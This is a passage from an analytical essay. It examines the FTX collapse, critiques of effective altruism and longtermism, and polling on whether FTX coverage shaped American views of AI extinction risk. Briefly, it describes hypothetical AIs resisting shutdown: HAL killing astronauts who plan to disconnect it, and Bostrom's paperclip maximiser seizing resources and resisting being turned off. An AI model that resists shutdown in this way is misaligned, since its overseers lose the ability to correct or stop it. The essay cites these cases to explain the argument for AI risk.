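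83,000,000 × 1,000,000 = 83 trillion people.

MacAskill and his colleague Hilary Greaves have noted that there could be 10^45 people in the Milky Way alone. With that figure, the calculation overwhelmingly favors the attack. Torres knew of no longtermist who was calling for anything like this, but the example shows that anyone who makes such calculations needs a separate rule against mass murder.

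MacAskill replied to this charge on Twitter after the collapse. He wrote that the movement had for years stressed integrity, honesty and "the respect of common-sense moral constraints", and that if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' money, he "must have thought he was above such considerations". Other effective altruists agreed in stronger language. *My reaction to FTX*, a post on the movement's forum, called it "grossly immoral" to make risky trades with depositors' funds without telling them.

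The movement's earlier advice partly supports MacAskill. In 2017, as Vice acknowledged, he and Benjamin Todd wrote that a person could become a banker in order to give money away but should not commit fraud to do so. They also wrote that in exceptional circumstances someone might do harm for a greater good, for instance if the expected benefits were a hundred times larger than the harms. That margin protects nobody if the benefits include trillions of future people. Torres had a further reason to distrust the movement's stated principles. MacAskill had said that he was most sympathetic to a more radical version of longtermism, and Torres considered the moderate version defended in MacAskill's book to be marketing.

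There is better evidence that Bankman-Fried and his colleagues held unusual views about risk. Before the collapse, Cowen asked Bankman-Fried about a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying the only one. *Fermi paradox and the St Petersburg paradox* reproduces the exchange, in which Bankman-Fried's first concern was whether the second Earth would really be additional. He felt "very strongly" that a utilitarian of Jeremy Bentham's type should be risk-neutral about social welfare.

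Each round of Cowen's game multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so a strict maximiser of expected value should always play again. After ten rounds, the expected number is

1.02^10 = 1.22 Earths,

which looks like a gain of 22%. But the chance that anything at all survives is

0.51^10 = 0.0012,

or about 1 in 840. In the very rare winning case there are 1,024 Earths, and these keep the average up. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, had written on her own blog that it "endorses double-or-nothing coin flips and high leverage", according to Vice. People who think this way about other people's deposits are dangerous to do business with.

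The attitude that Cowen drew out is hard to reconcile with wanting to prevent extinction. Someone whose first priority is human survival should be especially unwilling to stake the Earth on a coin toss. Longtermism doesn't require risk neutrality, and a trader can be reckless without caring about the distant future. So even if a theory about risk helped bring down FTX, it was not the fear of AI.

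It is also unclear how much any theory was to blame. The $160 million that the Future Fund had promised was only 2% of the $8 billion missing from customers' accounts. A critic can answer that Bankman-Fried was building a fortune to give away later, since he had talked of spending $100 billion on good causes. But his messages to Kelsey Piper weaken this explanation. He had once told her that unethical business does too much damage to be worth it, even for a good cause, and in the messages he admitted that he had said this for show. Vice took this to mean that he had accepted longtermism completely and dropped only its ethical restraints. It could equally mean that he had cared mostly about winning, in which case longtermism explains much less.

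Crary avoided this difficulty by calling the alleged fraud "a sideshow to the main event". She would have objected to longtermism even if every dollar had been honestly earned, because she thinks its abstract calculations obscure injustice. A longtermist who asks whether global warming could kill everyone may neglect the people it is already killing, many of them in poor countries that did little to cause it. Crary also asked why a robot takeover should take priority over environmental collapse, and suspected that longtermists preferred to focus on AI because it looked like a problem they could solve with their existing tools.

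That is a serious challenge to how longtermists rank dangers. A longtermist would naturally answer that AI is more likely than warming to kill everyone, but that answer depends on the four steps, which Crary doesn't examine. Her concern for people who suffer under systems they didn't choose would also apply to an AI catastrophe, if one is at all likely.

In his reply, MacAskill successfully defends the advice effective altruists gave one another. But a movement that encourages people to weigh enormous benefits against ordinary harms needs, besides good advice, people who can check a powerful donor's conduct and refuse his money. The Future Fund had no working safeguard of this kind.

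### Doubting the people and doubting the danger

If a computer scientist with no rich donors and no interest in moral philosophy had first published the four-step argument, the complaints about the Future Fund's forecasting, power and moral theory would not apply, but the argument would be just as strong or weak.

Critics have often moved between asking why effective altruists worry about AI and asking whether they are right to. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres and Gebru discuss why they grouped effective altruism, longtermism and related ideologies under a single acronym. Torres mentions that Nick Bostrom's institute shared office space with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years, which is good evidence about who influenced whom. According to *Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI [color him skeptical]* (2023), Cowen wondered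 in a talk at the University of St Andrews in December 2022 how, historically and sociologically, the fear of AI had become intertwined with work against malaria. A full answer would explain the fear without showing whether it is justified.

A reader who had taken the fund's figures on trust did have reason to look for others after November 2022. One source was that summer's survey of machine-learning researchers. Its even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by around 2060, multiplied by its median 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, give a rough probability of

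50% × 5% = 2.5%,

a little below the 3% to 9% implied by Beckstead's numbers. The two medians need not come from the same people, and FTX probably paid for part of the survey, but the answers came from the researchers. Dropping the Future Fund's forecasts therefore lowers the estimate without making the danger negligible.

Other surveys show that most experts have different priorities. When researchers described their biggest worry about AI in their own words, only 3% of 3,718 answers named existential risk, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. A larger group mentioned the control or alignment of future systems, and many more worried about how people would use AI. These answers don't measure how likely researchers think extinction is. Someone can put the risk at 2.5% and still worry more about surveillance, which is happening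 now.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, doubted the evidence from the survey of machine-learning researchers. He declined to take part in a later round because many of its questions seemed to him to come from the perspective of people who already feared doom. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some questions required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion. Someone who shares his doubt should put the risk below 2.5%, perhaps far below, and would have had the same reason to do so if FTX had been honest.

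## The view that the public hardly noticed

FTX could change what people thought about AI only if they connected the two. To do so from the news, they had to follow the bankruptcy, learn that Bankman-Fried was an effective altruist and then learn that effective altruists feared AI. Polls suggest that most American adults followed the bankruptcy but that very few learned he was an effective altruist.

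### How closely people followed FTX

A week after FTX's bankruptcy, the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 American adults how much they had heard about it. In YouGov's *Cryptocurrency, Charity, and Wealth* (2022), 17% said a lot, 42% a little and 41% nothing at all. FTX was a big story, but slightly smaller than Russia moving the American basketball player Brittney Griner to a penal colony. In YouGov's *Daily Survey* (2022), conducted a few days later, 19% had heard a lot about Griner's move and 47% a little.

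People can easily tell a pollster that they have heard "a little" about something, whether or not they have. Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, in *Media effects revisited*, gave 2,036 Americans a harder test between 22 November and 5 December by asking them to pick out which of five events had been in the news. The correct answer was FTX, which 66% chose. If the other four events were false and everyone who didn't know guessed at random, about 58% knew the answer, which is very close to YouGov's 59%.

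YouGov (2022) found that attention rose in December, after Bankman-Fried's arrest in the Bahamas. It was lower when his trial opened the next autumn, according to YouGov (2023). The latest figures come from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to effective altruism, which surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025.

| Date | Pollster | Subject | Had heard of it | Had heard a lot |
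|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–21 November 2022 | YouGov | FTX's bankruptcy | 59% | 17% |
| 17–20 December 2022 | YouGov | Bankman-Fried's arrest | 71% | 30% |
| 4–10 October 2023 | YouGov | His trial | 52% | 12% |
| February–April 2025 | Rethink Priorities | Bankman-Fried's name | 20% | – |
| February–April 2025 | Rethink Priorities | FTX's name | 16% | – |

Forgetting explains only part of the drop from 71% to 20%. YouGov described an event and asked how much people had heard about it, while Rethink Priorities asked people to tick the names they knew on a list. Someone who remembers a crypto boss with wild hair going to prison might answer "a little" to the first question and skip his name in the second. But some people evidently did forget, because both 2025 figures were two or three percentage points lower than when Rethink Priorities asked the same questions in the summer of 2024. Awareness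 in 2025 therefore understates how many people once knew the story.

People who followed the scandal didn't necessarily connect it with philosophy. In March 2023, Culpepper and colleagues asked 1,679 of their earlier respondents to choose among four possible causes. The two most popular were the moral failings of individual executives, chosen by 41% of Republicans and 18% of Democrats, and a lack of regulation, chosen by 31% of Democrats and 14% of Republicans. Some people who chose moral failings may have had effective altruism in mind, but someone who had never heard of it could have given either answer.

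The same researchers also ran an experiment in which 968 Americans read either an article about the fraud or a neutral one about an office-supplies company's strategy. The FTX article raised support for regulating cryptocurrency by 0.11 on a five-point scale. Since a whole article about the fraud moved opinion on crypto so little, a passing mention of AI in similar articles probably didn't move opinion on AI very much. This comparison holds even if people with no settled view are easier to influence, because many Americans had no settled view of cryptocurrency either. Two-thirds told YouGov that they didn't understand it well.

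### Claimed and verified awareness

In YouGov's November 2022 poll, 28% of respondents said they were familiar with effective altruism, which seems to contradict this view. That would be more than 70 million adults, making the movement about as well known as some national politicians. The true figure is almost certainly far lower.

Rethink Priorities included a made-up term, "Globally neutral advocacy", in its survey, and 8% of American adults said they had heard of it. Its report on an earlier survey, *How many people have heard of effective altruism?*, attributes such answers mostly to people not wanting to look ignorant. Few respondents lie outright. More often, they see a phrase made of familiar words, aren't sure whether they have heard it, and tick the box.

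Claimed awareness is the share of people who tick a term to say they have heard of it, and verified awareness is the share who can also say what it is. Rethink Priorities measured verified awareness of effective altruism by asking everyone who ticked the term and said they had at least a basic understanding of it to explain it in their own words. Its staff passed an answer on the strict test if it clearly referred to one of the movement's core ideas, such as doing as much good as possible through charity or careers, or to a person or scandal connected with it. Vaguer answers that hinted at those ideas passed only a looser test, and definitions copied from the internet failed both. In 2025, 12% of adults claimed to have heard of effective altruism, 1–2% passed the looser test and about 1% passed the strict one.

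Verified awareness is also an imperfect measure. Someone who read a good article in November 2022 may remember the name but not the meaning, and so fail the test. Others pass without having heard of the movement, because the words "effective altruism" are close to a definition. Some respondents may also have cheated. In the earlier survey, from April 2022, 2.8% of respondents claimed to know "gastronomic realism", a term so obscure that hardly anyone can have encountered it, but the share was 10.4% among those who passed the strict test on effective altruism. Rethink Priorities suspected that some had looked up the definition before writing it down, and thought its estimates were more likely too high than too low.

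A cruder method gives a similar answer. If people over-claim effective altruism as often as they over-claim the invented term, the true figure is

12% − 8% = 4%,

which is a seventh of what YouGov found.

Only 5% of adults claimed to have heard of longtermism, fewer than claimed to have heard of a term that doesn't exist, so the same subtraction leaves nothing. Some people do know the word, but too few for a national survey of this kind to detect.

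If FTX had taught the public about effective altruism, awareness should have risen after 2022, and there is no sign that it did. When YouGov repeated its question in October 2023, with Bankman-Fried back in the news because of his trial, 22% claimed to be familiar with effective altruism, down from 28%. Verified awareness also seems to have fallen between April 2022 and the summer of 2024, from 6.7% to 1–2% on the looser test and from 2.6% to less than 1% on the strict one. People are very unlikely to have forgotten effective altruism during two years in which its most famous supporter went on trial. Changes in the sampling or the checks more likely explain the fall, and they make it risky to compare the two surveys. *Pulse 2024*, which reports the later one, concludes only that awareness had not reliably increased since the crash. The surveys could have missed a rise of half a percentage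 point, or more than a million adults.

### From Bankman-Fried to effective altruism

In 2025, 20% of adults recognised Bankman-Fried's name and at most 2% could explain effective altruism, so no more than one in ten of those who recognised him could have explained the movement he gave money to. The rest knew him as a crypto fraudster, or perhaps only as a name. About 1–2% of adults recognised MacAskill and Bostrom, whom the early explainers presented as the thinkers behind the money. Roughly the same share claimed to know of a person Rethink Priorities had invented.

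People who had heard of the movement also rarely made the connection. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (2023), a post on the movement's forum, reports that Rethink Priorities surveyed American university students between November 2022 and February 2023, when the scandal was fresh. Of the 233 students who had encountered effective altruism, 13, or 5.6%, mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what the term meant or where they had first heard it. In a separate poll in May 2023, organisers of university groups rated their worry about how other students saw them at 3.8 out of 10. Only two mentioned FTX, both to say they had seen no effect.

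A commenter on the post pointed out a weakness in the student survey. A student who heard of effective altruism from a friend in 2020, and has thought less of it since the fraud, would truthfully answer "from a friend in 2020". To learn that her opinion had fallen, the pollster would have had to ask whether she had any concerns about the movement and what they were.

The post also summarises surveys of the general public from before and after the collapse. About 99% of people who knew of effective altruism didn't mention FTX, and their opinion of the movement was, if anything, slightly better afterwards.

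The 99% may be too high. In the 2024 survey, nine people out of 4,890 alluded to FTX when they explained effective altruism. Nine sounds negligible, but only 39 people in the whole sample passed the strict test, and all nine were among them, since a mention of FTX was enough to pass. So

9 ÷ 39 = 23%

of the people who clearly knew the movement described it partly in terms of the fraud, almost two years after it happened. If one adds the 34 people who passed only the looser test, the share is 12%. All nine had a negative opinion of effective altruism, and they made up more than half of everyone in the survey who did. Rethink Priorities' *Pulse*, the full report on the 2024 survey, suggests that FTX may be the only lens through which some people have encountered the movement.

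Hardly anyone noticed the connection, in other words, but it mattered a good deal to those who did.

### People who knew about both

The 2025 survey supports this. Among people who passed the strict test, the average rating of effective altruism was 4.4 for those who had heard of FTX and 5.6 for those who hadn't. If FTX made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance in fewer than one survey in a hundred. On the looser test, the averages were 4.5 and 5.5.

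That doesn't show that FTX caused the gap. About 1% of 5,600 people is only 56, so a few angry respondents can move the average considerably. People who have heard of FTX probably also follow the news more closely, and may have disliked the movement for its billionaires, its views on AI or anything else journalists wrote about it. Some critics of effective altruism may also have learned about FTX because they were already looking for reasons to object.

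The surveys soon after the collapse found an even larger difference, about 1.5 standard deviations, between people who knew about FTX and those who didn't. If opinions follow a bell curve, the average person who knew about FTX had a lower opinion of the movement than 93% of those who didn't. But according to the forum post, this estimate is very uncertain, and the same objections apply to it.

Data on effective altruists provide better evidence of the collapse's effect on opinion, because researchers could compare the same people before and after it. Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* reports on a survey of the movement's members in December 2022. Of the 951 who gave a rating for both periods, 43% were less satisfied with the movement after the collapse, 53% were equally satisfied and 4% were more satisfied. Most of the declines were one point out of ten. Average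 satisfaction was still about 7.5, but more than 30% of members said they had substantially lost trust in the movement's leaders or public figures.

Everyone else could judge effective altruism only from YouGov's one-sentence definition, which named none of the movement's causes. In November 2022, minutes after answering a question about Bankman-Fried, 61% approved of the idea and 15% disapproved. Eleven months later, 67% approved. Few people would disapprove of doing good efficiently, so these figures are weak evidence of the movement's reputation.

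Rethink Priorities used a more specific description that named risks from artificial intelligence among the movement's causes. In 2025, 57% of people who hadn't heard of effective altruism reacted positively, down from 64% in 2024, and 7% reacted negatively. FTX probably didn't cause the decline, since fewer people remembered it in 2025 than in 2024.

These groups differ so much in size that even a strong reaction among the informed barely affects the nation as a whole. Suppose that FTX caused the entire gap of 1.2 points and that all of the 1% of adults who clearly knew the movement had heard of FTX. The average rating across all adults would then fall by

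1% × 1.2 = 0.012 points.

### How many people could have met longtermism through FTX?

No pollster asked people whether they had learned about longtermism from news about FTX, but the survey figures allow a rough estimate. The United States has about 260 million adults, and 5% of them claim to have heard of longtermism. For effective altruism, verified awareness of about 1.5% is one-eighth of the claimed 12%. If the same ratio holds for longtermism, the number of adults who know what it means is

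260,000,000 × 5% × 1/8 = 1.6 million.

Some of them learned about it from books, friends or university courses. Among the 73 people in the 2024 survey who could explain effective altruism on either test, nine alluded to FTX, or 12%. If the same share of those who know longtermism learned about it from FTX coverage, that makes

1,600,000 × 12% = about 200,000 adults,

or fewer than one in a thousand.

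Both assumptions are doubtful. Longtermism scored lower than the invented term, so nearly all of the 5% could be mistaken, which would put the answer close to zero. On the other hand, people can learn a word from a news story and later define it without mentioning the story. If half of the 1.6 million owed their knowledge to FTX, that would still be only 800,000 people, or 0.3% of adults.

This counts people who remembered the idea in 2025, and many more may have read about longtermism in 2022 and forgotten it. The 17% of adults who had heard a lot about the bankruptcy in its first week amount to 44 million people. Suppose that one in ten of them came across an explanation of longtermism, and that people who had heard only a little came across none. Then

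44,000,000 × 1/10 = 4.4 million adults

met the idea, at least briefly. The one in ten is a guess. With one in fifty the result is about 900,000, and with one in three it is nearly 15 million. Using the 30% who had heard a lot about the arrest in December would raise each of these numbers by about three-quarters.

If 4.4 million people had read about longtermism and remembered the movement behind it, verified awareness of effective altruism would have risen by 1.7 percentage points, roughly doubling its level in the later surveys. Rethink Priorities found no reliable increase, so most of these readers must have forgotten what they read, or there were fewer of them, or they already knew about the movement. Some probably did already know, since several million adults could explain effective altruism in April 2022, and awareness was highest among graduates, who were also likely to read long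 newspaper articles about FTX.

Most of the early explainers gave AI a sentence or less, so only a fraction of the 4.4 million can have learned why anyone thought it was dangerous. A few readers may have learned about AI safety without learning about longtermism, for example from the articles in Fortune and the New York Times that were almost entirely about AI. Those articles don't change the result much unless their readership was enormous.

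FTX coverage may have given a few million Americans their first look at longtermism, or at the people warning about existential risk from AI, but very few remembered it clearly. A few million people is a large audience for a philosophical idea, but a tiny share of the public.

### What the surveys could not measure

All these surveys are American, so they say nothing about opinion in Britain or anywhere else.

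The surveys also measure opinion of effective altruism, not of AI risk. They would not detect whether someone vaguely associates "AI safety" with fraud but has forgotten why. The 2024 survey included questions about both FTX and AI, so its data could show whether people who know of FTX worry less about AI than others of the same age, education and politics. That would still be only a correlation, but it would address the question much more directly than a rating of effective altruism does.

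Another reason for caution is that most of the evidence on verified awareness comes from one pollster, Rethink Priorities, which has ties to the movement. It worked with the Centre for Effective Altruism on its first survey of this kind and on the survey of members after the collapse. Its reports also discuss which parts of the public the movement should try harder to reach. It might therefore have preferred to find that the scandal did little harm. Its own staff also decided which answers counted as real knowledge.

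On the other hand, a movement that wants to grow has no obvious reason to welcome a finding that 98% of the country can't say what it is. Rethink Priorities also published the results that look worst for effective altruism, including the lower ratings among people who knew of FTX and the loss of trust in leaders. YouGov and Culpepper and colleagues had no ties to the movement, and their figures set a limit on how many people followed the FTX story. But neither tested whether people understood effective altruism, so an independent pollster would still need to replicate that finding.

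A bigger problem is that a national sample contains almost nobody from the small groups whose opinion matters most to AI policy. With 5,600 respondents, each person in the survey stands for about 46,000 adults. If there are 10,000 congressional aides, AI researchers and technology journalists in the country, one would expect the sample to include

10,000 ÷ 46,000 = 0.2

of them. Their opinions could have collapsed without moving the national figures.

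These groups were also far more likely to make the connection. Rethink Priorities estimates that awareness of effective altruism could average over 10% at elite American universities, and expects it to be high among young people in Silicon Valley. A commenter on the 2023 forum post suggested that machine-learning researchers, academics and technology workers in the San Francisco Bay Area might think worse of the movement than its members or the general public, because they knew enough to have heard about the scandal but had no loyalty that would make them forgive it. A reply said that nobody seemed to be planning to survey them. The post mentions claims that people who work in policy were "unusually spooked by FTX". One of its authors guessed that effective altruists in policy overestimate how much outsiders care about the movement's troubles, but he had no survey of officials to support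 this.

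## Whether the public had met the idea before

A few million Americans may have read about AI risk in an article on FTX, but some of them already knew of the subject. The idea that AI could end humanity had reached the public decades earlier. FTX coverage was more likely to be someone's first account of the argument for that idea, or of the people making it.

### Fear of AI before FTX

Monmouth University asked Americans about AI and human survival in April 2015, four years before Bankman-Fried founded FTX. Of the 1,005 respondents, 30% had never heard the term AI. Interviewers explained what it was before asking how worried people were that intelligent machines could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. In all, 44% were worried, 16% very and 28% somewhat, according to the Monmouth University Poll (2023), which repeated the question eight years later.

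In October 2014 Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat", and in December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Both warnings made headlines, so the 2015 figure doesn't show what people thought before hearing such warnings.

Films had introduced the public to the idea much earlier. Trippenbach and colleagues name *The Matrix*, *Terminator*, *Westworld* and *Ex Machina* as the stories through which people imagine losing control of AI. They think these films help audiences grasp the danger but also make it look like a superhero plot. Some films even include part of the argument for AI risk. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it, which is a fair illustration of why a machine with a goal might resist being switched off.

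General suspicion of AI is also old. In 1987, 39% of Americans told another polling company that AI would do more harm than good to society. Monmouth asked the same question and got 42% in 2015 and 41% in 2023.

AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022, updated until 2024) lists several more polls from before the bankruptcy. In 2017, Morning Consult asked whether AI was humanity's greatest existential threat, which was close to Musk's wording, and 50% agreed while 31% disagreed. The 50% figure is probably too high, because people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them. When the Brookings Institution offered a more neutral choice in 2018, 32% called AI a threat to humans and 24% said it was no threat. That same year, the research group GovAI asked what would follow if machines could do almost all economically relevant work better than people. Only 12% expected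 an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, but another 22% expected a bad one on balance.

These polls disagree about how many people were worried, but even the lowest figure amounts to tens of millions of adults.

### Why the rise to 55% says little about FTX

When Monmouth repeated its question on 26–30 January 2023, 55% were worried, 11 points more than in 2015. The rise may have had causes other than FTX, which had gone bankrupt eleven weeks before the poll. ChatGPT had come out eight weeks before it, and 60% of the respondents had heard of ChatGPT or similar products. The share who had heard "a lot" about recent developments in AI had also risen from 12% to 35% over the eight years between the polls.

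The size of the rise is uncertain too. The 2023 poll had 805 respondents and a margin of error of 5.7 points. If the 2015 poll was about as precise for its size, the true rise could be from roughly 3 to 19 points.

FTX coverage probably didn't reach enough people to cause a rise of 11 points, which represents

260,000,000 × 11% = 28.6 million adults.

If 4.4 million people came across an explanation of longtermism in FTX coverage, and all of them went from unworried to worried, the national figure would have risen by 1.7 points. Many of them were already worried, so the actual effect would have been smaller.

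Monmouth's data don't prove that ChatGPT caused the rise either. People who had heard a lot about recent AI developments were about as worried as people who had heard little or nothing. If news about AI had been frightening people, those who had heard more of it would probably have been more worried.

Another series of polls is better timed. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said they were more concerned was 37% in November 2021, 38% in a poll of 12–18 December 2022, and 52% by early August 2023.

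The December poll began on the day of Bankman-Fried's arrest, when public attention to FTX was near its peak, yet concern about AI had changed by only one point in thirteen months. It then rose 14 points in less than eight months. The question covers every kind of concern, including jobs and privacy, so fear of extinction may have had little to do with the rise. FTX may also have made some people take AI less seriously while ChatGPT made others more nervous, with the two effects cancelling out in December. But the polls show little sign that FTX had a large effect of its own on how Americans felt about AI.

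### Where people could have met the argument

Many Americans already accepted parts of the four-step argument. In a survey from about 2021 listed by AI Impacts, 52% thought AI would become smarter than humans and 51% thought humans wouldn't be able to control it. These beliefs are close to the first and last steps. After the bankruptcy, Tiku gave her Washington Post readers the same two steps in a sentence on why people feared AI, which contained nothing new for about half the country.

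The public was much less familiar with the second step of the argument, which concerns value alignment. Respondents to GovAI's 2018 survey worried about surveillance and cyberattacks but did not treat value alignment as a priority. Without that step, a catastrophe seems to require a malicious person or a machine that hates people.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, explained the missing steps, and Musk recommended it to his Twitter followers that August. Bostrom argued that intelligence and goals are separate, so a very intelligent system could have a stupid aim. In his best-known example, a system whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips. It resists shutdown because it can't make paperclips when it is off, and it takes people's resources because it can use them to make more. Someone who finished the book would have understood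 the second and third steps far better than someone who read any of the early FTX explainers. But the book is dense philosophy, and many more people must have seen Musk's recommendation than read it.

In his accessible book *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated a one in ten chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century. The general public could therefore find a published estimate two years before the Future Fund announced its own.

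By far the biggest publicity came in the summer of 2022. Crary, who had no wish to flatter the movement, writes in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* that MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* became a best-seller, with a New Yorker profile, a review featured on the cover of Time, an appearance on *The Daily Show* and an endorsement from Musk. Most of the attention was favourable. She calls it a "coming out party" for a tradition that was already influential in Silicon Valley and at elite universities but that few outsiders had noticed.

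The people most likely to read a long article about Bankman-Fried's philosophy in November had probably already seen flattering coverage of MacAskill in August, three months before the bankruptcy. The fraud may have hurt more because it disappointed them, but it can't have given them their first impression of longtermism.

Some people who knew longtermism well in November 2022 may still have had no better idea of why AI was dangerous than they had got from *Terminator*. MacAskill's book covers the whole long-run future, with AI as one danger among several, and a television interview about it leaves little time to explain why a trained system might acquire the wrong goals.

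### The people and organisations

FTX coverage has its best claim to being the public's first exposure when it comes to the people and organisations behind the warning, but they had also been covered earlier. The New Yorker published a long profile of Bostrom and his Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in November 2015. A month later, newspapers around the world covered the launch of OpenAI, a non-profit co-chaired by Musk that promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. By 2022, a regular reader of serious magazines could have known for seven years that institutes were working on this problem and that rich people were funding them.

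These earlier stories each concerned one man or one institution, while the articles by Kahn, Tiku and the New York Times described a field, with its donors, grantees, student recruits, and opponents in AI ethics. Because they were also news about a fraud, they reached people who would never choose to read a profile of a philosopher. FTX coverage was therefore probably where many newspaper readers first saw AI safety described as a funded movement. Few of them seem to have remembered it, since few Americans could later explain effective altruism or recognise Bostrom's name.

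The public soon had other chances to encounter the idea. In May 2023, Reuters quoted Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute in a story about public fear of AI, which the Philippine newspaper BusinessWorld reprinted. The reporter introduced the institute as the organisation behind an open letter that Musk had signed. The story did not mention Bankman-Fried, so readers could first learn of an AI safety group without hearing about him.

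### ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023

In the winter of 2022–23, FTX and ChatGPT were about equally well known. A week after FTX's bankruptcy, 59% of Americans had heard about it, and 71% had heard about Bankman-Fried's arrest in December. In January, 60% had heard of ChatGPT or something like it. But people could follow the whole FTX story without learning that it had anything to do with AI, which was not possible with ChatGPT. ChatGPT users could also see what AI could do, which made the first step of the argument for AI existential risk easier to believe.

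The warnings that followed the FTX coverage had AI as their main subject. The pause letter came first, in March 2023. On 1 May, Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who had won the Turing Award for his part in developing modern neural networks, announced that he had left Google so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had spent his career building the technology and could get public attention without being linked to a philosopher or a crypto exchange. The one-sentence statement on extinction came at the end of that month.

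All this attention did not lead many people to look into the subject. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and Britain's AI summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. These are narrow phrases, and a frightened person might have typed "Geoffrey Hinton" or "will AI kill us" instead. Still, if a warning of human extinction signed by the heads of the leading AI companies sent few people to look it up, a line about rogue AI in an article on missing customer deposits is unlikely to have sent many.

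Daily worry about AI also rose only slightly after Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement, which were probably the two most prominent warnings about AI that the public had ever received. Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 Americans in April, before both warnings, how much they worried in daily life about the negative effects of AI, and 28% said a fair amount or more. When it asked again in early June, after both, the share was 32%, according to AI Impacts' list. FTX coverage contained only a tiny fraction as much about AI as these warnings did, so it is unlikely to have raised worry more.

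### High concern when asked, low concern otherwise

The public looks much more frightened in other polls from that spring. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of 9–15 May 2023, 61% of 4,415 adults said AI posed risks to humanity and 22% disagreed. In April, YouGov found that 46% were concerned that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". But in Rethink Priorities' April poll, 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42% picked nuclear war.

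These results can all be right because they measure different things. The table orders several polls roughly by how strongly the question suggests AI to the respondent.

| What the pollster asked | Country and date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI pose risks to humanity? | United States, May 2023 | 61% |
| Are you concerned that AI will end the human race? | United States, April 2023 | 46% |
| Is extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years? | United States, April 2023 | 22% |
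| The same within 10 years? | United States, April 2023 | 9% |
| Which of these are most likely to cause extinction? (list with AI on it, up to three choices) | United States, August 2025 | 16% |
| Name the three likeliest causes of extinction (no list) | Britain, July–August 2024 | 9% |

The August 2025 figure comes from YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Nuclear war led that list with 55%. In the Western countries where YouGov asked the question, 9% to 16% chose AI.

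YouGov's April 2023 poll shows how naming a danger produces concern about it. Before mentioning any cause, the pollsters asked whether people were concerned about the end of the human race, and 43% were. When asked later about specific causes, 46% were concerned that AI would cause it, and 66% that nuclear weapons would. These answers are inconsistent, since anybody concerned about extinction by nuclear war is concerned about extinction. People find a disaster easier to imagine once someone has told them how it might happen. In the same poll, 25% were concerned that an alien invasion would cause human extinction. When YouGov limited people to three choices in 2025, only 2% chose aliens.

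An open-ended question, with no list of answers to choose from, is the best guide to whether people already had the idea in mind. Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults such a question in the summer of 2024, and 9% named AI, robots or something similar, while 58% named climate change. An earlier survey of the same kind by another organisation found about 7% naming AI in the United States and 11% in the Netherlands. About 17% of Britons had picked AI from a YouGov list in 2023, nearly twice the share who named it unprompted. It was rare for a list to raise an answer's share in this way, and climate change had a higher share without one.

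Rethink Priorities suggested two explanations for the gap. People may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until somebody mentions it, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but feel silly writing down "robots". Rethink Priorities' American poll tried to test for such embarrassment by asking people how many *others* expected AI to cause extinction within ten years. The median guess was 13%, while 9% said they themselves thought it at least moderately likely. A few people may have been hiding their fears, or they may just have overestimated everyone else's.

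Nobody seems to have asked an open question like this before November 2022. If 7% of Americans had named AI in both October and December, one could say with some confidence that FTX had introduced hardly anyone to the danger. The earlier polls all mentioned AI first, so their results don't separate people who had worried about it for years from people who began worrying when they were asked. Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 that the topic was probably new to most respondents and that some of their answers might be "pseudo-opinions", made up on the spot.

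The polls contradict each other about who is worried. In Monmouth's January 2023 poll, 61% of people aged 55 and over were worried, compared with 46% of those under 35. Ten weeks later, YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Monmouth's use of telephone interviews and YouGov's use of an online panel hardly explain this reversal, so small differences between polls about extinction are weak evidence.

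### Worry in 2026

Comparisons over time are safest when one pollster repeats the same question. Concern in YouGov's polling fell from 46% in April 2023 to 36% by the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs, then stood at 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June (YouGov, 2025). A simpler explanation for the decline than a lasting taint from FTX is that the letters and resignations of 2023 were no longer front-page news. Bankman-Fried was convicted and sentenced during the decline, which someone could cite as evidence of a taint, but public awareness of FTX was falling too.

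In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called for slower AI development. Politico commissioned the research firm Public First to poll 2,064 adults in the middle of that month. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.

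Those three groups add up to the 63% in the headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds warned of "moderate risk". But 26% chose "moderate" and 37% chose something worse, so the article makes the public sound more united and less alarmed than it was.

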